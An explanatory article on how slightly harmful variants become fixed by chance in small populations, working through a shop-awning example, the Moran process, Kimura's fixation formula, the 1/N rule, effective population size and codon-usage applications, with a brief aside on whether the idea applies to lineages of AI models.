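# How disadvantageous variants become fixed by chance in small populations

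## What does it mean for a worse variant to win by chance?

Natural selection tends to make versions that reproduce well more common than versions that reproduce badly. But reproduction also depends on luck, and in a small population luck can outweigh a small difference in quality. A version that reproduces less well than its rivals therefore sometimes spreads until the rivals are gone. Population geneticists, who study how the genetic make-up of populations changes over generations, have worked on this outcome since the 1920s. Their reasoning requires very little biology and applies wherever people or organisms copy things and there is room for only a limited number of copies, so a row of shops can serve as an example.

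### Four shops on a street

Suppose a street has room for exactly four shops, three with red awnings and one with a green awning. From time to time a newcomer picks one of the four at random to imitate, then picks one of the other three at random, buys it, and reopens it as an exact copy of the shop being imitated, awning included. The shops change in no other way, and for now newcomers do not care about awnings.

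With probability 1/4, the first newcomer imitates the green shop. The other shops are all red, so the newcomer replaces a red one and the number of green awnings rises from one to two. With probability 3/4, the newcomer imitates a red shop. The owner who then sells up is the green one a third of the time, so the green awning disappears with probability 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4. In the remaining half of cases, one red shop replaces another and the number of green awnings stays the same. The number is therefore as likely to rise as to fall. The same holds with two green shops (1/3 up, 1/3 down) and with three (1/4 each way).

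A street with both colours eventually becomes uniform. With one green shop or three, there is at least a 1/4 chance that the next newcomer makes it uniform. With two of each colour, there is a 1/6 chance that the next two newcomers do. A uniform street then stays uniform, because newcomers have no shop of the other colour to imitate. The chance that both colours survive a hundred newcomers is therefore below one in 9,000, and a street that starts with one green shop becomes uniform after five or six newcomers on average. *Genotype by random environmental interactions gives an advantage to non-favored minor alleles* states the general result that, in a population of cells, the offspring of a single cell will with certainty eventually replace all the others.

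Starting from one green shop out of four, the first change in the number of green shops leaves either none or two, with equal odds. With two green and two red shops, each colour is equally likely to win. Green therefore takes over with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, without needing to be any better than red. We can also get this result by noting that every shop on the final street will trace its colour back to the same original shop. Since newcomers treat the four original shops alike, each has a one in four chance of being that shop.

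Now let green be slightly worse. Newcomers find the green awning a little off-putting, so they are nine tenths as likely to imitate a given green shop as a given red one. However many green shops there are, their number is now nine tenths as likely to rise as to fall, so each change is upward with probability 9/19, about 47%, instead of 50%. The same steps as above give green a 45% chance of winning from two shops (81/181) and a 21% chance from one (9/19 × 81/181). Each of the three red shops has about a 26% chance. The green shop is the least likely of the four to become the model for the whole street, but not by much. Green would take over around 21 of a hundred such streets.

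The green awning's 21% chance depends heavily on the street being short. Biologists call the copying scheme the Moran process, and Pecho, Tkadlec and Nowak (2026) give the formula for the chance of winning in *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process*. On a street of 100 shops, with one green awning and the same handicap, the chance is about three in a million, compared with one in a hundred for an awning that newcomers do not mind. The order of events matters much less. *Amplifiers of selection for the Moran process* distinguishes the scheme above, where copying comes first, from one where a member of the population dies first and the others then compete for the gap. Under the second scheme, the off-putting green awning would win 22% of the time on the street of four shops, instead of 21%.

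### The terms

A *variant* is one of several heritable versions competing in a population. "Heritable" means only that copies keep the features of the original. The red and green awnings are variants, and so are two forms of a gene or two types of AI model.

*Fitness* is the average rate at which carriers of a variant leave copies, relative to their rivals. If the red awning has a fitness of 1, the off-putting green one has a fitness of 0.9. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) reviews the many ways biologists define the idea precisely. The standard definitions use the expected number of offspring or the expected share of the next generation, so the green awning is still less fit even if it takes over the whole street. If fitness meant actual success, a worse variant could never win, by definition.

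The *selection coefficient*, s, is the proportion by which a variant's fitness differs from that of its rivals. Newcomers copy the off-putting awning 10% less, so s = 0.1 against it. A variant that lowers its carrier's fitness is *deleterious*, and one that has no effect on fitness is *neutral*, as the green awning was while newcomers did not care about it.

Even when s is known accurately, chance affects whether a variant takes over. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated population of 20, in which a variant with a 12.5% advantage appears repeatedly but takes over only about one time in four. They also point out that a new variant is more likely to die out when luck causes more variation in how many offspring individuals leave, and they loosely compare this to a weak signal in a noisy channel.

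Biologists call this luck *drift*, meaning random change in a variant's share of the population, caused by chance in which individuals reproduce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* illustrates it with a blindfolded person drawing coloured balls from an urn. A large handful will have nearly the same mix of colours as the urn, but a small one may well not. If each handful sets the mix for the next urn, the mix changes randomly from one generation to the next, and it changes more when the handfuls are smaller.

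Philosophers of biology disagree about whether it counts as drift when a less fit type happens to outreproduce a fitter one. John Beatty thought in 1984 that such a change is "more a matter of random drift", and worried that this blurred the line between drift and selection. Roberta Millstein replied that we should look at the process and not at the result. If newcomers did mind the awning, it affected who got copied, so on her view the process was selection with an improbable outcome. Robert Brandon counts any departure from the expected rate of reproduction as drift, provided that sampling error caused it. The green awning wins 21% of the time on either view. The definition above is closer to Brandon's, mostly because it is convenient to have one name for the luck that affects both neutral and deleterious variants.

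*Fixation* occurs when every member of the population carries the variant. The *fixation probability* is the chance that a variant, starting from a given number of copies, reaches fixation before disappearing. For a single green awning, it was 25% in the neutral case and 21% in the deleterious one. A deleterious variant can become fixed only because the population is limited in size. J. B. S. Haldane's early method, which Smith and colleagues describe, set no limit on the number of copies of a new variant, and under it a deleterious variant always dies out. Later models that held population size constant gave such variants a chance above zero.

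New variants come from *mutation*. On the street, a mutation would be a newcomer who imitates a red shop but hangs a green awning by mistake. Mutation gives a worse variant more than one chance to take over. If ten off-putting green awnings appear one after another, each on an otherwise red street, the chance that at least one of them takes over is about nine in ten. Mistakes can also go the other way, and a red awning that appears on an all-green street has a 29% chance of taking over. The color that fills the street most of the time therefore depends partly on which mistake newcomers make more often.

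### Worse, or better in a way the observer missed?

A disadvantageous variant is fixed by chance when it takes over even though its fitness is lower with all its advantages counted. For example, a visitor who believes that green awnings put newcomers off might find a street where every awning is green. The visitor may be right, and green awnings spread by luck. Or green awnings may have an advantage that the visitor overlooked, in which case they spread by ordinary selection.

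A variant that is copied less often than its rival can still have an overall advantage. Pecho and colleagues study a *replacer*, a variant whose copies always displace a member of another type and never one of their own. On the street, this would mean that anybody who imitates a green shop always buys out a red one. Even if newcomers imitate green 10% less often than red, green takes over 31% of the time, compared with 25% if it were neutral. Somebody who recorded only how often newcomers imitated each colour would wrongly conclude that a disadvantaged variant had been lucky, because green's advantage lay in which shops its imitators bought out. Such variants exist in nature. In fruit flies, a protein called dMyc can turn cells into "super-competitors" that trigger the death of neighbouring cells of other types.

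The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a long argument among biologists about the land snail *Cepaea nemoralis*. Its shells are pink, brown or yellow, with up to five bands, and the mix differs from one population to the next. Biologists disagreed over whether these differences arose by chance or because each colour suited its surroundings. In the 1950s Arthur Cain and Philip Sheppard looked for matches between shells and backgrounds, on the theory that camouflage protected the snails from predators. Maxime Lamotte, who studied more than 900 populations, compared the small ones with the large ones. The small populations differed more from each other, as expected if chance were at work, because drift is stronger in small populations. Lamotte did not rule out camouflage, and on this account both it and chance were at work.

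Lamotte's approach depended on comparing many populations, and the shop example shows why one is not enough. A green awning takes over 29% of streets if newcomers prefer it by 10%, 25% if they are indifferent, and 21% if they dislike it by 10%. Someone who first thought "better" and "worse" equally likely, and then saw green win a single street, should favour "better" by odds of only about four to three. Telling the disliked awning reliably from the neutral one would take something like a thousand streets. So a single win is very weak evidence about whether a variant was worse, and an argument that a worse variant won by chance needs independent evidence about its fitness.

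### From Wright to Ohta

Ronald Fisher published the first analysis of chance changes in gene frequencies, now called drift, in 1922, according to *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*. But he thought that evolution worked mainly through selection in very large populations, where drift has little effect. Sewall Wright gave chance a much larger part in *Evolution in Mendelian Populations* (1931), especially in small and partly isolated groups, and the two argued about it for the rest of their careers. In 1968, Motoo Kimura argued in *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level* that proteins seemed to change so fast that many of the mutations responsible must be neutral, and fixed by drift rather than selection. Neutral variants are no worse than their rivals, but in 1973 Tomoko Ohta extended the idea to slightly harmful ones, in what became known as the nearly neutral theory.

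### Why the question comes up for AI

*Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* applies the theory of genetic drift to things people learn from one another, and in the last few years people have begun to ask whether it might also apply to AI models. Only a few developers build the most capable models, and a new model usually owes a good deal to an earlier one, because its developer reuses data, code and training methods or starts from an existing model. A succession of models that descend from one another in this way is a *lineage*. If there are only four or five serious contenders, the lineages resemble a small population, and one that is less safe or less cooperative than the others might come to dominate by chance, even if those traits lose it some customers or investment. It isn't obvious that unsafe models do lose customers or investment, or that developers choose which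 models to build on in roughly the way the theory describes.

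## How likely is a worse variant to take over, and where does the 1/N rule come from?

We could work out the four-shop street by hand because it has only three mixed states. With a hundred or a thousand competitors we need a formula, and the street's copying scheme has an exact one.

### One birth and one death at a time

The Moran process works like the shop example. At each step, one member of a population of N reproduces, with a chance proportional to its fitness, and then a random member dies, whatever its fitness. *Population Genetics and Evolution* (2018) describes a version in which the parent may be the one that dies, whereas in the shop example the shop being bought was never the one being copied. This difference affects only how many steps pass without any change.

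Suppose that i of the N members carry the variant, and that its fitness is r when everyone else's is 1. A variant with a selection coefficient of s against it has r = 1 − s. The number of carriers rises when a carrier reproduces and a non-carrier dies, which happens with probability proportional to i × r × (N − i). It falls when a non-carrier reproduces and a carrier dies, which happens with probability proportional to (N − i) × i. The two probabilities differ only by the factor r, so a rise is always r times as likely as a fall, however many carriers there are.

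The fixation probability follows from this constant ratio, and Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, derive it in a few lines. Write F(i) for the chance that a variant with i copies reaches fixation. The next time the number changes, it goes to i + 1 with probability r/(1 + r) and to i − 1 with probability 1/(1 + r). F(i) is therefore the average of F(i + 1) and F(i − 1), weighted by those probabilities, and rearranging gives

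F(i + 1) − F(i) = (1/r) × [F(i) − F(i − 1)].

In words, each extra copy adds 1/r times as much to the chance of winning as the copy before it did. We also know that F(0) = 0, since a variant with no copies has lost, and that F(N) = 1. All the additions together must therefore come to 1:

F(1) × (1 + 1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/r^(N−1)) = 1.

Summing the series gives the general result,

F(i) = (1 − r^−i) / (1 − r^−N).

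For the off-putting green awning, r = 0.9 and N = 4, so the terms in the series are 1, 1.11, 1.23 and 1.37. They add up to 4.72, and 1/4.72 is the 21% we found before. If the variant is neutral, every term is 1 and F(i) is i/N.

The derivation uses only one fact about births and deaths, the ratio of falls to rises. Traulsen and Hauert also describe an imitation process, in which an individual compares its payoff with that of a role model. It usually switches strategy if the role model is doing better, but sometimes it adopts the worse strategy. If the payoff gap stays the same however many individuals follow each strategy, the ratio is again constant and the same formula holds.

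For a harmful variant, 1/r is greater than 1, so each additional copy raises its chance of fixation by more than the one before. Even with 900 copies in a population of 1,000, a variant with a 1% disadvantage has only a 37% chance of fixation, so the better variant is still more likely to take over. A neutral variant with 900 copies would have a 90% chance.

### The chance for a single new copy

A new variant normally starts from one copy, so F(1) matters most. The table gives F(1) for three population sizes and three levels of disadvantage.

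| N | Neutral | s = 0.1% | s = 1% | s = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9.96% | 9.6% | 5.9% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.95% | 0.58% | 3 in a million |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.058% | 4 in 10 million | about 2 in 10^47 |

In a population of 10, a 1% disadvantage hardly changes a variant's chance of taking over. In a population of 100, it lowers that chance by about two fifths compared with a neutral variant, and in a population of 1,000 it removes practically all of it. On average, a variant with a 1% disadvantage must appear about 170 separate times before it takes over a population of 100, and more than two million times before it takes over a population of 1,000.

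The same disadvantage can thus barely matter or make takeover very unlikely, depending on population size. N × s = 1 in the entries for N = 10 with s = 10%, N = 100 with s = 1%, and N = 1,000 with s = 0.1%, and in each the harmful variant has a little under 60% of a neutral variant's chance of taking over.

### The curve behind the 1/N rule

This is no coincidence. When s is small, 1/r − 1 is close to s, and r^−N is close to e^(Ns), where e is about 2.718. The fixation chance of a single harmful copy is then close to s/(e^(Ns) − 1). The neutral chance is 1/N. Dividing one by the other, and writing S for N × s, the scaled selection, we get

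chance relative to neutral ≈ S/(e^S − 1).

S combines population size and disadvantage into one number. For a variant with an advantage of the same size, the corresponding expression is S/(1 − e^−S).

| S | Harmful variant, relative to neutral | Helpful variant, relative to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 2.31 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 5.03 |
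| 10 | 0.0005 | 10.0005 |

Under the usual form of the 1/N rule, selection has little effect on a variant when s is smaller than about 1/N. This threshold is the row for S = 1, but the chance of fixation falls smoothly through it. A variant at the threshold is already 42% less likely to become fixed than a neutral one, so "effectively neutral" is a loose description of it. The term fits well at S = 0.1, where the reduction is 5%. A variant with twice the threshold disadvantage still becomes fixed almost a third as often as a neutral one. Fixation becomes rare only around S = 5, and each further unit of S divides the chance by roughly two and a half.

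In *Formal properties of the probability of fixation*, McCandlish, Epstein and Plotkin (2013) describe this smoothness precisely using the logarithm of the fixation probability, which shows proportional changes. The logarithm's slope changes steadily across the range of S, and at neutrality it is exactly halfway between its two extremes. Raising S from 0 to 0.1 cuts a harmful variant's chance of fixation by about 5%, and raising it from 10 to 10.1 cuts it by nearly 9%. So selection already affects variants far below the threshold, and the same small increase in S has at most twice the proportional effect far above it.

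The table's two columns also differ by exactly S in every row, as McCandlish and colleagues point out. In an unlimited population, a helpful variant would have a chance of about s and a harmful one would have none. A finite population adds the same amount to both chances when the fitness effects are equal in size, so this addition is the harmful variant's entire chance. It is large at S = 1 and negligible at S = 10.

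The curve is an approximation, and it becomes inaccurate when s is large. In *Fixation of a Deleterious Allele under Mutation Pressure and Finite Selection Intensity*, Assaf and Mobilia (2010) studied how long a harmful gene takes to become fixed and found that approximations of this kind are accurate only if N × s² is much smaller than 1. The curve uses N × s as its exponent, which is only the first term of the exact exponent, N × (s + s²/2 + …). With N = 1,000 and s = 1%, N × s² is 0.1 and the curve is only 4% too high. With N = 100 and s = 10%, N × s² is 1, and the curve gives 4.5 in a million where the exact chance is 3.0 in a million. McCandlish and colleagues avoid most of this error by defining s as the difference between the logarithms of the two fitnesses. In very small populations the curve is unnecessary because the exact formula is easy to calculate.

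### Kimura's general formula

Kimura's work on neutral mutations in 1968 came after a more technical result. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, treated a variant's share of the population as a quantity that moves continuously, a little at a time, and asked how likely it is to reach 100% before it reaches zero. If the share is x, let M be the average change in x per generation and V the variance of that change. M represents selection, and V represents luck. The chance of fixation from a starting share p is then

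u(p) = ∫₀^p G(x) dx / ∫₀^1 G(x) dx, where G(x) = exp(−∫ (2M/V) dx).

Any model for which one can write down M and V can go into this formula, including models in which the effect of a gene depends on whether an individual has one copy or two. For the simplest case, in which each copy of a gene adds the same advantage s, the formula reduces to

u(p) = (1 − e^(−4Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns)).

This has the same form as the Moran result. Kimura noted that the method applies to organisms with one or two sets of genes, and to organisms that reproduce asexually.

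Kimura also applied the formula to a case that the Moran process, as described above, leaves out. The population is so large that luck in who reproduces hardly matters, but a gene's advantage fluctuates at random from one generation to the next. In his example, the gene starts at 1% of the population and has an average advantage equal to a tenth of the variance of the fluctuations. Its chance of taking over is about 3%. The other 97% of the time, the gene that is worse on average takes over, or comes so close to 100% that the difference has no practical importance.

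### Why some books write 1/2N or 1/4N

Kimura's exponent is 4Ns, and the Moran exponent is Ns. Textbooks may give thresholds of 1/N, 1/(2N) or 1/(4N), which differ by up to a factor of four, mostly because their authors count different things.

One factor of two comes from the number of gene copies each individual carries. Humans and most other animals are *diploid*, meaning they carry two copies of each gene, so N individuals hold 2N copies. A single new neutral copy has a 1/(2N) chance of fixation. Bacteria are *haploid*, meaning they carry one copy, so the neutral chance is 1/N.

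The other factor of two comes from how the model handles generations. Kimura's calculation follows the *Wright–Fisher process*, named after Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher, in which the whole population is replaced at once. In Traulsen and Hauert's description, all N individuals produce many offspring in proportion to their fitness, and N of those offspring, drawn at random, form the next generation. In the Moran process, chance also affects how long each member lives, and so how much time it has to reproduce. Drift over N replacements is therefore twice as strong as in one Wright–Fisher generation. Assaf and Mobilia give the equivalent relation that, without selection, N/2 replacements in the Moran process correspond to one Wright–Fisher generation. Selection must therefore be twice as strong in the Moran process to have the same effect.

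The next table shows the consequences for a population of 100 and a 1% disadvantage.

| Model | Neutral chance | Exponent | Chance with s = 1% against | Disadvantage at which the exponent is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haploid, Moran | 1% | Ns = 1 | 0.58% | 1/N = 1% |
| Haploid, Wright–Fisher | 1% | 2Ns = 2 | 0.32% | 1/2N = 0.5% |
| Diploid, Wright–Fisher | 0.5% | 4Ns = 4 | 0.038% | 1/4N = 0.25% |

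"A 1% disadvantage in a population of 100" can therefore mean fixation chances that differ by a factor of fifteen. Some authors also define s as the effect of carrying two copies of the variant, not one, which makes the diploid exponent 2Ns.

The choice of threshold also affects which mutations researchers count as harmful. Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers (2006), in *From Bad to Good*, simulated populations of 1,000 RNA molecules that reproduced in separate generations, and classed a mutation as harmful if it lowered fitness by more than 1/N, or 0.1%. Because generations were separate, the exponent in Kimura's formula is 2 at this threshold, so a mutation just past it would still become fixed about 31% as often as a neutral one.

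From here on, S means N × s as in the Moran process, unless a source uses another convention.

### How long it takes

In *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, Antal and Scheuring calculated the average time to fixation for the version of the Moran process in which a parent may be the one that dies. If a single neutral copy takes over, it does so after N(N − 1) replacements on average. In a population of 100 that is 9,900 replacements, or 99 generations of N replacements each. On the street, where nobody buys the shop they copy, the average is (N − 1)², so a neutral green awning that takes over does so after an average of nine newcomers.

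Most new copies die out, and this takes much less time than fixation. Altrock and Traulsen (2008), in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, give the average time until a neutral newcomer has either taken over or disappeared as N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N − 1)) replacements. For N = 100 this is about 520 replacements, or five generations. They also show that the timing depends on the copying rule. Under their imitation rule, fixation and loss take twice as long as in the Moran process, but the fixation probability of a neutral copy is still 1/N.

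These times are averages, and individual cases vary widely. Kimura's *The length of time required for a selectively neutral mutant* shows that in a diploid Wright–Fisher population of N individuals, a neutral copy that becomes fixed takes an average of 4N generations to do so, or 4,000 generations in a population of 1,000. The standard deviation is a little over half of that average.

When a harmful variant does take over, it needs less time on average than a neutral one, even though selection works against it. Antal and Scheuring proved that the worse of two variants, when it takes over, takes exactly as long on average as the better one does when it takes over.

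Any sequence of rises and falls that takes a variant from one copy to N must contain N − 1 more rises than falls. Each time its number of copies changes, a worse variant entering a population of the better one rises with probability r/(1 + r) and falls with probability 1/(1 + r). For a better variant entering a population of the worse one, these probabilities are reversed. Each rise is therefore r times as likely for the worse variant, and each fall is 1/r times as likely, so every fall cancels one rise. The remaining N − 1 rises make the worse variant r^(N−1) times as likely to follow the sequence, whatever its length. Worse variants therefore take over less often, but when they do, each sequence is as likely as it is when a better variant takes over.

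A harmful variant that becomes fixed, like a helpful one, spreads faster than a neutral one. The longer a harmful variant stays at an intermediate share, the more opportunities selection has to remove it, so those that become fixed are mostly those that spread quickly by chance. In a large population, a harmful variant with S = 5 that becomes fixed takes about 78% as long as a neutral one, and one with S = 10 takes about 55% as long.

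The calculations so far assume that the variant's fitness stays constant throughout, which can easily be false. In simulations by Cowperthwaite and colleagues, fitness depended on how closely a molecule's folded shape matched a target, so the effect of one mutation could depend on others. More than half of the initially harmful mutations that became fixed had stopped being harmful by then, because a later mutation in the same molecule made them beneficial. Harmful mutations also became fixed more often than many standard models predict. Fixation was still rare, at roughly one in 100,000 of all mutations. Applying the formula above to a mutation's initial fitness would therefore attribute to chance alone what was partly due to selection.

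### The long run

A variant that has disappeared can reappear by mutation and become fixed again. To know how often a population will be in the worse state, we need the chance of each variant replacing the other.

Suppose new variants are rare enough that each one disappears or takes over before the next arrives. In a population of 100, a neutral newcomer leaves the population mixed for about five generations, so if one arrives every hundred generations, the population is uniform about 95% of the time. We can then treat it as switching between two states, all-better and all-worse. The rate of switching to the worse state is the rate at which worse variants arise, times their chance of fixation. The rate of switching back is the rate at which better variants arise, times theirs. In the long run,

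odds of finding the population in the worse state = β × r^(N−1).

Here β is the mutation bias, the rate at which worse variants arise in an all-better population divided by the rate at which better variants arise in an all-worse one. The other factor, r^(N−1), is the ratio of the two fixation chances, because the worse variant is r^(N−1) times as likely as the better one to follow any given route to fixation. McCandlish and colleagues call this identity "remarkable (albeit well-known)".

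On the street of four shops, r^(N−1) is 0.9³, or 0.73. If newcomers make mistakes equally often in both directions, the street will be all green, the off-putting color, about 42% of the time. If they hang a green awning by mistake 1.4 times as often as a red one, the street will be all green slightly more than half of the time.

With a 1% disadvantage and no bias, a population of ten is in the worse state 48% of the time, a population of 100 27% of the time, and a population of 1,000 about 0.004% of the time. If worse variants arise three times as often as better ones, these figures rise to 73%, 53% and about 0.013%. Bias and selection balance when S is about equal to the natural logarithm of the bias β, so a threefold bias offsets S of about 1.1 and a hundredfold bias offsets S of about 4.6. Bias therefore has a large effect near the 1/N threshold but very little effect far above it.

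With only two variants, takeovers by the better and worse variants must alternate, so half of all takeovers are by the worse one, whatever the population size. In a large population, takeovers are far less frequent, and each period in which the worse variant is fixed is short.

The result extends to many variants. If every variant mutates into every other at the same rate, the long-run share of time that a population spends with a given variant is proportional to that variant's fitness raised to the power N − 1. Suppose there is one best variant and twenty others that are each 1% less fit. In a population of 100, each of the others has a weight of 0.37, compared with 1 for the best. Because there are twenty of them, their combined weight is 7.4, and the population has the best variant only 12% of the time.

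Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, showed that this kind of formula is mathematically the same as the one for a physical system that exchanges heat with its surroundings. *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* explains that the logarithm of fitness corresponds to energy with the sign reversed, and population size corresponds to the inverse of temperature. A small population therefore behaves like a hot system, which often visits unfavourable states. The paper calls the contribution of mutation a "mutational entropy".

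*Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* compares finite populations with the limit of a very large population, using the Moran formula for each step from one type to another. A finite population can always step to a worse type, so it never stops moving, and its long-run distribution doesn't depend on where it started. In the limit of a very large population, such steps are impossible, so the population stops once no single mutation would improve it, even if a much better type lies beyond a slightly worse one.

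### An example from the genetic code

Biologists have applied the long-run formula most directly to codons. A cell reads a gene three letters at a time, and each group of three, called a codon, specifies one amino acid, the building block of proteins. Most amino acids have several codons, so a mutation can change one codon to a synonymous one without changing the protein. Synonymous codons usually differ very little in fitness, so they are a good place to look for the effects of drift.

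Li and Bulmer, after whom the model is named, applied the argument above to this case. Stikeleather, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Translation accuracy in E. coli*, use the model to identify preferred codons in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. If P is the share of places in the genome that have the preferred one of two codons, then

P = 1/(1 + β × e^−S).

This is the long-run formula again, with e^−S in place of r^(N−1). A bacterium has thousands of sites where either codon would work, and each site is in effect a separate run of the same process. The share of sites with a given codon at one moment therefore stands in for the share of time that one site spends with that codon. Here S = 2 × Ne × s, the Wright–Fisher convention for haploids, where Ne is the effective population size, a measure of how much drift a real population experiences.

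Suppose mutation away from the preferred codon is twice as common as mutation towards it, so β = 2. Without selection, the preferred codon occupies only a third of the sites. Its share is 58% at S = 1, 79% at S = 2, 91% at S = 3 and nearly 99% at S = 5. If Ne is 100 million, S = 2 corresponds to a fitness difference of one part in a hundred million. That difference is too small for any laboratory competition between two strains to detect, but over a long enough time it more than doubles the preferred codon's share.

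We can also run the calculation backwards to estimate S from codon frequencies. Suppose a codon occupies a third of the sites in rarely used genes, where the choice of codon hardly matters, and 79% in heavily used genes. The odds in favour of the codon rise from 0.5 to nearly 4, a factor of about 7.4, and the natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2. S is therefore about 2 in the heavily used genes, if the mutation bias is the same in both groups.

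This gives the strength of selection but not the reason for it. One popular explanation was that preferred codons make the cell less likely to insert a wrong amino acid. Stikeleather and colleagues measured such errors across all the proteins they could detect in *E. coli* and found about two per thousand amino acids. The codons that dominate heavily used genes were no more accurate than their synonyms, so their advantage apparently comes from something else.

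Mutation bias also needs an independent estimate. Without one, a codon that is common only because mutation keeps producing it would look like one that selection favours. *Estimating the evolutionary fitness of specific synonymous codon changes* starts from measured mutation rates in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, calculates how common each codon would be if mutation and drift were the only forces, and then adds selection. Because fruit flies are diploid, the exponent in its formula is twice the difference in 2Ns, or 4Ns.

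A third influence can look like selection. When cells repair mismatched DNA, they tend to favour the letters G and C, whether or not this benefits the organism. *The Patterns of Codon Usage between Chordates and Arthropods are Different* includes this bias in a Moran model of all 64 codons, where it has the same exponent as fitness, N − 1. A codon rich in G and C can therefore spread despite a mild disadvantage, and the bias would look just like a fitness advantage to anyone who knew only which codons had become fixed.

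## What besides a small head count weakens selection?

The formulas so far treat N as a simple head count and assume that a variant's disadvantage never changes and that individuals do not differ in any other way. Real populations rarely meet these conditions, and most departures from them weaken selection. A harmful variant can therefore become fixed in a population that looks far too large for this to happen.

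### Effective population size

Suppose a street has 1,000 shops, but in each generation a magazine picks ten of them at random and newcomers imitate only those. Luck then matters as much as it would on a street of ten shops. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* derives the general result that if only R individuals serve as models in each generation, drift is as strong as in a population of R, however many others there are. R is then the *effective population size*, the Ne of the codon formula, which is the size of an idealised population that would show as much drift as the real one. The idealised population is usually a Wright–Fisher one, which is why the formula contains 2 × Ne × s.

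In most populations, some parents leave many more offspring than others, which can reduce the effective population size (Ne) below the head count (N) and so weaken selection. *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation* (Waples, 2024) gives a rule of thumb for a diploid population of constant size: Ne/N ≈ 2/(1 + φ), where φ is the variance in the number of offspring per parent divided by the mean. If parents differ only by chance, φ is about 1 and Ne is close to N. If the variance is four times the mean, Ne is 40% of N. An unequal sex ratio matters less, since it must be nearly eight to one to reduce Ne as much.

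Waples also gives the example of ten parents with 75 offspring between them. If each parent leaves either five or ten, Ne is about ten. If one parent leaves 50, another leaves 25 and the rest leave none, Ne is 1.8. Reassigning six of those offspring, one each to six of the childless parents, raises Ne only to 2.0, although eight of the ten parents now have offspring. Ne also depends on the time span. A few dominant male elephant seals father nearly all the pups in any one year, but if each male holds a harem for only a year or two, many males get a turn, and Ne over a whole generation falls much less than one year's breeding would suggest.

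In one survey that Waples cites, the median effective population size (Ne) was 24% of the census size, with 9% for invertebrates and 48% for birds. *Framework for assessing genetic variation in livestock* gives a median of 3% across more than 500 breeds. Human Ne is around 10,000, against a census of almost 8 billion. Ne can also exceed the census size if offspring are spread among parents more evenly than chance would produce, and one estimate for a mosquito species puts it at 3.7 times the census. Conservationists often assume a ratio of 10%, but according to *The Importance of Effective Population Size in Conservation and Biodiversity Monitoring*, published ratios sometimes differ twentyfold even for species that are easy to study. *A Comparative Analysis of Long-Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes* (Lewin and Eyre-Walker, 2026) reports that Ne varies by nearly four orders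 of magnitude across 120 species.

### Why one bad generation counts for so much

Ne also falls when a population shrinks for a while, which biologists call a *bottleneck*. Suppose a haploid population has 1,000 members for nine generations and ten members for one. In a Wright–Fisher population of N, two individuals have the same parent with probability 1/N, which measures how much drift a generation contributes. The nine large generations contribute 9 × 0.001 = 0.009 and the small one contributes 0.1, for a total of 0.109. A constant population with the same total drift would contribute 0.0109 per generation, so Ne is 1/0.0109, or about 92.

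This kind of average, the reciprocal of the mean reciprocal, is called the *harmonic mean*. It is much lower than the ordinary average of the ten sizes, 901, because one of the ten generations accounts for 92% of the drift. If the crash keeps recurring, a variant with a 1% disadvantage becomes fixed about a third as often as a neutral one. In a constant population of 1,000, the ratio would be about 4 in 100 million.

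A steady population of 500 experiences much less drift than one that now has 1,000 members but recently fell to ten. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* compares the two when one learner in ten invents something new. The steady population should have 223 variants in use and the one that crashed only 41, although the paper adds that culture may recover from a crash much faster than genes do.

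Comparing Ne with N over several generations requires the same kind of average for both. Waples gives an example in which Ne is always 40% of N, while N varies between 30 and 1,000. Dividing the harmonic mean of Ne by the ordinary mean of N gives 11%. According to Waples, a widely cited estimate that Ne is about a tenth of N came from mixing averages this way.

The balance between selection and drift also takes time to adjust when a population changes size. Müller, Kaj and Mugal (2022), in *A Nearly Neutral Model of Molecular Signatures of Natural Selection*, calculated that it adjusts sooner after a decline than after an increase. A population that has recently grown can therefore show the effects of its earlier, smaller size for a long time.

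### Good and bad company

Some individuals leave more copies because of other variants they carry, and which variants occur together is partly luck. On the street, newcomers copy the whole shop. Suppose 99 of 100 shops have red awnings and the other has a green awning, which makes newcomers 10% less likely to imitate it. Then a random shop invents a coffee recipe that makes newcomers 50% more likely to imitate it.

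The green shop has a 1/100 chance of being the one that invents the recipe. If it does, its fitness is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, and it takes over the street 26% of the time. The green awning's chance of taking over is therefore about 0.26%, nearly 900 times the three in a million it would have without the recipe. Newcomers like the awning no better than before, and it spreads because they want the coffee.

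A harmful variant can spread along with a favoured one, which biologists call *hitchhiking*. The favoured variant is the *driver* and the harmful one is the *passenger*. The driver's benefit must exceed the passenger's harm. A passenger can even be a variant that raises the mutation rate. *Progress and open problems in evolutionary dynamics* (2018) describes bacterial strains with greatly raised mutation rates, which can spread because they occasionally produce a beneficial mutation, and other harmful mutations can spread with them.

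*Background selection* is the loss of variants that sit near harmful mutations on the same chromosome. When selection removes a harmful mutation, it also removes the variants linked to it, whether or not they are useful. Only chromosomes without harmful mutations can supply the variant that eventually becomes fixed, so the population behaves as if it were smaller. In the simplest case, the effective population size, Ne, is N × (1 − U/s), where N is the head count, U is the rate at which harmful mutations arise per individual and s is the fraction by which each one reduces fitness. If 1% of newborns acquire a mutation that reduces fitness by 10%, about a tenth of the population carries one at any time, and Ne is about a tenth lower than N.

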